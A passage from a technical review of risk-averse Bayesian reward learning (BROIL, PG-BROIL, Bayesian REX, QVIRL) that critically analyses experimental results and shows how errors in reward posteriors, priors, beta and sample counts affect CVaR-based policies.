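Of the two advantages over Bayesian REX, the one in the uncertain region is better supported. If the standard deviations describe 300 independent episodes, the difference of 11.8 steps in that region is 5.7 times its standard error, while the difference of 7.5 steps at the target is only 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance. But episodes from the same trained policy are not independent, and with three seeds the real uncertainty could be much larger.

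Javed and colleagues explain that both the mean and the most likely reward function had a positive weight on the uncertain region, so agents that planned for either one had a reason to enter. But this positive weight must come from sampling error. Since no demonstration entered the region, reversing the sign of its weight leaves the probability of every preference unchanged. If the prior also treats both signs alike, the weight's exact posterior mean is zero. An agent planning for the exact mean would be indifferent to the region and cross it whenever it was in the way. If the sampling error had gone the other way, Bayesian REX would have avoided the region, as PG-BROIL did.

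PG-BROIL is less exposed to this accident because it needs only a few samples with a strongly negative weight. At λ = 0.15 and α = 0.9, the two worst samples together receive 86.5% of the weight in its objective. In this respect, the experiment supports the basic argument for BROIL.

The value of this caution depends on what the region does, and counting steps in it as a fault assumes that it is harmful. In the earlier version of the task, the region was worth a bonus with probability 0.8, so an arm that avoided it would usually have lost reward.

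### Atari Boxing

In the Atari game Boxing, the score is the number of hits the agent lands minus the number it takes. Javed and colleagues trained an agent briefly, recorded four of its games, ranked them by score, and used the three preferences between games next to each other in the ranking. The reward features record whether the agent hit its opponent, got hit, or stayed away.

With three seeds, 100 test episodes, α = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5. The five baselines scored 1.7, 1.6, 0.5, −0.2 and −15.0, with standard deviations between 4.7 and 8.2.

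The mean and most likely reward functions both put a high weight on landing hits. An agent that plans for either one stays close to its opponent and ignores the risk of being hit. PG-BROIL also had to do well under reward samples that penalize being hit, so it learned to defend itself as well as attack. Unlike the uncertain region, being hit affects the true score, but the preferences apparently gave too little information about its weight.

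The gap to the best baseline is 22 points. If the standard deviation of 13.5 reflects differences between seeds, the mean of three seeds has a standard error of about 8 points. The gap would still be more than twice the standard error of the difference, but three seeds are too few to estimate the gap well.

### The choice of λ and the limits of the tests

For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the λ that performed best in the test. This favours PG-BROIL, because the best of several noisy results is likely to be partly lucky. If they tried five equally good values in Boxing, for example, and each average had a standard error of 8 points, the highest average would overstate the true performance by about 9 points. Correcting for this would considerably shrink the gap between PG-BROIL and the baselines, but would not close it.

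A poor choice of λ can lose most of the benefit. In TrashBot, the published averages suggest a fall from 8.4 pieces of trash at λ = 0.8 to about 1.6 (the Bayesian REX result) at λ = 1. Javed and colleagues don't explain how they chose λ = 0.15 for Reacher, and they don't describe it as the best value. The best settings were 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing, which are too far apart to suggest a default.

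The higher scores also need an explanation beyond the BROIL objective. Planning for the mean reward gives, by definition, the highest average return over the posterior, so with perfect training PG-BROIL could not beat Bayesian REX on average across many tasks whose true rewards were drawn from that posterior. It can score higher on a particular task if the mean represents the true reward badly, if the posterior is wrong, or if the mean reward is harder to train on. All three are possible with a handful of preferences and 20 samples. Each task has only one true objective, so the results cannot show how often caution would have lowered the return instead.

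The learned rewards in these tasks use only two or three binary features, which the researchers chose by hand. PG-BROIL handles continuous states and actions, but these tests don't show how it would perform with a reward learned directly from camera images, which Javed and colleagues leave to future work. For Reacher and Boxing, they generated the preferences from the true reward or game score, so the rankings contained no human mistakes. They did not test PG-BROIL on a physical robot.

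## Where the reward samples come from and how their errors reach the policy

BROIL and PG-BROIL both take a fixed set of reward samples as input, so their protection against risk is only as reliable as those samples. Generating the samples often takes more computation than optimizing the policy and can introduce several kinds of error.

### A random walk through reward functions

Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability of a reward function only up to a constant. That constant is a total over all possible reward functions, which is usually impossible to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids it by comparing two reward functions at a time, so that the constant cancels. For Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm repeats four steps:

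1. Propose a weight vector w′ close to the current one, w.
2. Plan for w′ to obtain its optimal Q-values, Q*, and insert them into the Boltzmann likelihood.
3. Divide the prior times the likelihood for w′ by the same product for w.
4. Move to w′ if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio. Record the current weights either way.

If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the share of recorded samples in each region approaches its posterior probability. In the nine-cell grid with β = 1, the severe red weight has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.74, and the mild one has a prior of 0.9 and a likelihood of 0.51. The ratio of prior times likelihood, severe to mild, is 0.074/0.459 = 0.16. A walk that proposes switching between the two weights at every step accepts 16% of the moves to the severe weight and all of the moves back. In the long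 run, 14% of its samples are at the severe weight, which equals that weight's posterior probability.

Step 2 takes the most computation. Changing the penalty for red can change the best route from any cell, so the algorithm has to solve a new planning problem for every proposal, including those it rejects. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for their gridworld and accepted about 40% of the proposals, so roughly 1,200 of the planning solutions were for rejected reward functions.

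The time needed to plan for each proposed reward function hardly matters on a small map. On a 3,600-cell grid, BROIL's linear program took about two minutes. If planning for one reward function on that grid took a second, 2,000 proposals would take 33 minutes. In a video game, reinforcement learning can take hours or days for a single reward function. At five hours each, 2,000 proposals would take more than a year.

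Consecutive samples from the walk are also correlated. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, 300 samples estimate a mean only about as precisely as 100 independent ones. Keeping every fifth sample, as Brown and colleagues did, reduces the correlation but leaves fewer samples.

### Preferences instead of planning

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which removes the planning step by changing the likelihood. The method learns from pairs of trajectories, each pair labeled to show which trajectory is better. A person can provide the labels, or researchers can generate them automatically by recording a learner as it improves or by adding noise to good demonstrations.

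Let Φᵢ be the undiscounted feature counts of trajectory i. The probability of the labels under weights w is

P(labels | w) = ∏ exp(β wᵀΦⱼ) / (exp(β wᵀΦᵢ) + exp(β wᵀΦⱼ))

where the product runs over all pairs in which trajectory j is the better one. The formula contains no Q*, so evaluating it takes neither planning nor further contact with the environment. The algorithm computes the feature counts once, and each proposal then costs only a few multiplications. On a laptop, Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew about 330 samples per second.

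An agent can also learn more from a well-chosen comparison than from a demonstration. Suppose someone watches both routes from the top right corner of the nine-cell grid and prefers the detour. Without discounting, the shortcut has a return of −2.5 under the mild red weight and −12 under the severe one, while the detour has −4 under both. With β = 1, the probability of this preference is 0.18 under the mild weight and almost 1 under the severe one. Observing it raises the probability of the severe weight from 0.10 to 0.38, whereas the demonstration from the centre raised it only to 0.14.

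However, the labels depend on w only through wᵀ(Φⱼ − Φᵢ). If both trajectories in every pair contain equal amounts of a feature, the labels carry no information about its weight. More generally, with k features and m preferences, the likelihood is constant along at least k − m directions of the weight space, and only the prior determines the posterior along those directions. In the robot-arm task of Javed and colleagues, for example, none of the ranked demonstrations entered the uncertain region, so only the prior determined the posterior for that region's weight.

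Bayesian REX also doesn't use the indirect evidence an expert provides by taking a detour around a cell. If that cell has its own feature, Bayesian REX can learn about it only from a ranked trajectory that enters the cell.

For tasks with camera images, Brown, Coleman and colleagues first train a neural network on auxiliary tasks that need no reward labels. They then freeze every layer except the last, so the reward is linear in the learned features. The posterior represents uncertainty about the last layer's weights, but not the possibility that the features are poor.

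### Inferring Q-values first

A newer approach keeps the demonstrations and the Boltzmann likelihood but reverses the order of the calculation. Going from a reward function to Q* requires planning. Going back takes a single step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

In the centre of the nine-cell grid, for example, moving down has a Q* of −1.95, and the best Q* in the next cell is −1, so the reward of the centre cell must be −1.95 + 0.95 = −1. An algorithm can therefore propose Q-values, evaluate the likelihood directly, and compute the matching rewards to apply the prior.

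ValueWalk, the MCMC method that Bajgar, Abate and colleagues introduced in 2024, works this way. It avoids repeated planning, but a random walk still becomes slow with many unknown values. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the walk with variational inference, which fits a distribution of a chosen form to the posterior by gradient descent. They call the method Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (QVIRL).

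QVIRL uses a Gaussian distribution over Q-values. For each Q-value, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation, and a short vector that determines how strongly that Q-value correlates with the others. The correlations matter because adding the same constant to all Q-values in a state leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the data may determine differences between Q-values much better than their levels. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated actions and penalizes reward distributions far from the prior.

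The formula for R takes the maximum of several Gaussian variables, which is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL therefore replaces the maximum with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance, using a method Clark published in 1961.

Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on two Atari games from raw pixels, with 20 expert trajectories per game:

| Method | Pong score | Space Invaders score |
|---|---|---|
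| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |

IQ-Learn estimates a single Q-function, without uncertainty. AVRIL, an earlier variational method from Chan and van der Schaar (2021), gives a distribution over rewards but only one estimate of the Q-values. QVIRL roughly matched IQ-Learn and gave much higher probability to expert actions in held-out games. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders on one graphics processor.

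Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method trained from raw pixels. Bayesian REX had already learned reward posteriors from Atari images, but it used preferences and frozen features. The Atari results show that QVIRL can learn to play well, but they don't show that the tail of its posterior is accurate, because the paper reports CVaR policies only for gridworlds.

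### Mean and CVaR policies on gridworlds

The gridworld test is close to BROIL. On the 100 random grids of 64 cells, Bajgar and colleagues planned one policy for the mean return under each method's posterior and another for CVaR alone, which corresponds to λ = 0. They write the tail level as 0.1, meaning the worst 10%, or α = 0.9 in BROIL's notation. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 posterior samples as the reference for scoring. In each grid, 0 is the return of random behaviour under the true reward and 100 is the best possible return:

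| Policy | True reward | Posterior mean | Posterior CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
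| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 ± 1.4 | −17.1 ± 1.3 |

With ValueWalk's samples, planning for CVaR instead of the mean lowered the posterior mean return by 4.4 points and raised CVaR by 2.2, while the return under the true reward hardly changed. With QVIRL's samples, it lowered the posterior mean return by 16.8 points and raised CVaR by only 0.7. On these averages, the CVaR policy has a better BROIL score than the mean policy when λ is below 0.33 with ValueWalk, but only when λ is below 0.04 with QVIRL.

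QVIRL's mean policy is 5.7 points behind ValueWalk's on the posterior mean, while its CVaR policy is 12.4 points behind on CVaR. ValueWalk has an advantage because these scores are computed under its own posterior. But the gap is also larger for the CVaR policies under the true reward, at 8.9 points compared with 4.6 for the mean policies. Bajgar and colleagues conclude that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less accurately than its mean.

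The Gaussian form is a plausible reason. In a separate test on a three-by-three grid, several reward posteriors had a longer tail on the bad side. A Gaussian is symmetric, so even one with the right mean and variance understates how bad the worst cases are.

AVRIL's posterior is far too narrow. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward of a cell only 52% of the time, compared with 90% for QVIRL. Yet AVRIL gained the most from planning for CVaR, even in mean return. This contradicts Bajgar and colleagues' remark that CVaR planning lowered the mean return for all methods, and they don't explain the gain. The gain shows that planning for CVaR can sometimes help even with a bad posterior, but AVRIL's CVaR policy was still much worse than either of QVIRL's policies.

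The policy that is optimal for the true reward has a posterior CVaR of −4.1 because it crosses cells that are harmless but that the demonstrations leave uncertain. An agent that doesn't know the true reward can't tell these cells from dangerous ones, so one drawback of caution is that the agent avoids both.

ValueWalk's mean policy scores 112.1 under the posterior and 75.4 under the true reward, so the posterior means need some care. If the posterior were exactly right, the two returns would agree on average over many grids, at least before rescaling. Part of the gap may come from the rescaling, which inflates posterior returns on grids where the true reward leaves little to gain.

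The prior may also contribute. Bajgar and colleagues drew all cell rewards from one Gaussian and then made the best 10% of cells terminal, so the agent can never stay in a cell that good. The learner's prior doesn't account for this and still allows very high rewards in the other cells. The learner may therefore overestimate the reward from staying in a promising cell.

### Why errors in the posterior affect CVaR more than the mean

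Suppose the posterior understates the probability of a bad reward function by δ, and the policy's return under that function is g lower than under the others. The estimated mean return is then too high by δ · g. The estimated CVaR can be too high by as much as δ · g/(1 − α), because CVaR divides tail probabilities by 1 − α. At α = 0.95, this maximum error is 20 times the error in the mean.

In the nine-cell grid, the shortcut's return is 9.02 lower under the severe red weight than under the mild one. If the severe weight has a true probability of 3% but the posterior assigns it 2%, the shortcut's mean return is off by 0.09 and its CVaR by 1.8.

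Sampling error also affects CVaR more than expected return. For a policy whose return has a standard normal distribution across the posterior, the mean of 20 independent samples has a standard deviation of 0.22. The worst of the 20, which is the CVaR estimate at α = 0.95, has a standard deviation of 0.53.

### A wrong β

The risk of a wrong β is greatest when a demonstrator makes mistakes and the user assumes a reliable one. Suppose the red weight really is severe, but the demonstrator starts in the top right corner and carelessly steps down into red. Counting only the choice between down and left, and starting from a prior of 10%, the posterior probability of the severe weight is:

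| Assumed β | Probability of the severe weight | Route at λ = 0, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2% | detour |
| 1 | 0.006% | shortcut |

With β = 1, the agent takes the shortcut at every λ.

A β that is too low leaves the posterior too wide, which usually lowers return rather than safety. Brown and colleagues report very similar results over a range of β, except in the one cell where β = 10 made the return form depart from the demonstration.

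Bajgar and colleagues tested wrong values of β more systematically. They simulated experts with four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behavior, and trained QVIRL on each expert with each value. With few demonstrations, QVIRL worked best when the assumed β was below the true one. Overall, slightly underestimating β was better than overestimating it. They measured the probability of the optimal action, so the test doesn't show how much a wrong β changes CVaR.

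They suggest inferring β together with the Q-values in future work. A BROIL user could also pool reward samples from several values of β, since the method accepts samples from any source. Optimizing CVaR would then also guard against some of the uncertainty about the demonstrator.

### A wrong prior

More demonstrations usually correct a wrong prior, but not where the data are uninformative. These are also the places where BROIL's caution matters most. In the nine-cell grid with β = 1, the demonstration from the centre multiplies the odds of the severe weight by only 1.45, so the final probability is still mostly the user's guess. At α = 0.95, the agent takes the detour if that probability is above the following thresholds:

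| λ | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14.2% |
| 0.9 | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 0 | 0.7% |

Low values of λ make the agent less dependent on the exact prior in one respect. At λ = 0, the decision is the same whether the severe weight has a probability of 2% or 20%. But the decision does depend on whether a rare possibility has a probability above or below 0.7%, and few users could justify such a precise guess.

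The prior also limits the size of the weights. Javed and colleagues describe this limit inconsistently. In the main text, they say that the weight vectors in the robot-arm task have length 1, but in the appendix they say that the absolute values of the weights sum to 1. Switching between these rules can change which route BROIL selects, as the rescaled grid example showed.

### Missing features

If the reward depends on something the features don't include, every reward sample is wrong in the same way. Suppose the top middle cell of the nine-cell grid has a slippery patch that could damage the robot, but the features describe the cell as ordinary white. The detour crosses this cell, yet its computed return is −3.71 under both red weights, so it appears to carry no risk. An agent with a low λ therefore chooses the detour and runs into the patch more often than a risk-neutral agent would.

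Baseline regret doesn't correct for missing features, because it is computed from the same incomplete feature counts. A designer can add a feature that marks anything unlike the demonstrations, so that its weight stays uncertain and BROIL treats it as a risk. In the robot-arm task, the indicator for the uncertain region served this purpose, but Javed and colleagues defined it by hand, whereas a real robot would have to detect new objects itself.

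### Too few samples in the tail

For their tasks with learned rewards, Javed and colleagues ran the random walk for 20,000 steps, discarded the first 500 and kept one sample in every 975, which left 20 samples. Such wide spacing probably makes the samples close to independent, but it discards almost all the information about the tail. In TrashBot, the tail contained only one sample, compared with 20 in the machine-replacement experiment.

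With so few samples, a dangerous reward function may not be on the list at all. For independent samples, the chance of missing it is:

| Posterior probability of the reward function | 20 samples | 300 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 82% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 74% | 14% |

A short list of samples can also exaggerate a danger. If a reward function with a probability of 1% appears once among 20 samples, it gets a probability of 5% and fills the entire tail at α = 0.95. With the correct probability, it would make up at most a fifth of the tail.

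No setting of λ or α can make up for a reward function that is missing from the list, that has zero prior probability, or that a large β has practically eliminated. Checking the policy on a second set of samples can reveal that the first set was too small, but not that β or the prior is wrong or that a feature is missing, because both sets share those errors.

### Asking for better demonstrations

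An agent that can still request demonstrations can reduce its uncertainty about the reward instead of acting cautiously. Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL's posterior to choose the states from which an expert should demonstrate next. On the random grids, with one five-step demonstration to start and up to 30 further requests, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk. AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, probably because its uncertainty estimates did not update properly with the new data.

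A rule from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is to request demonstrations where the value at risk of the policy loss is high. In a simulated lunar landing task, this did substantially better than requesting demonstrations from random states. For BROIL, the most useful demonstration would separate the reward samples in the tail from the rest. In the nine-cell grid, that would be a demonstration from the top right corner.
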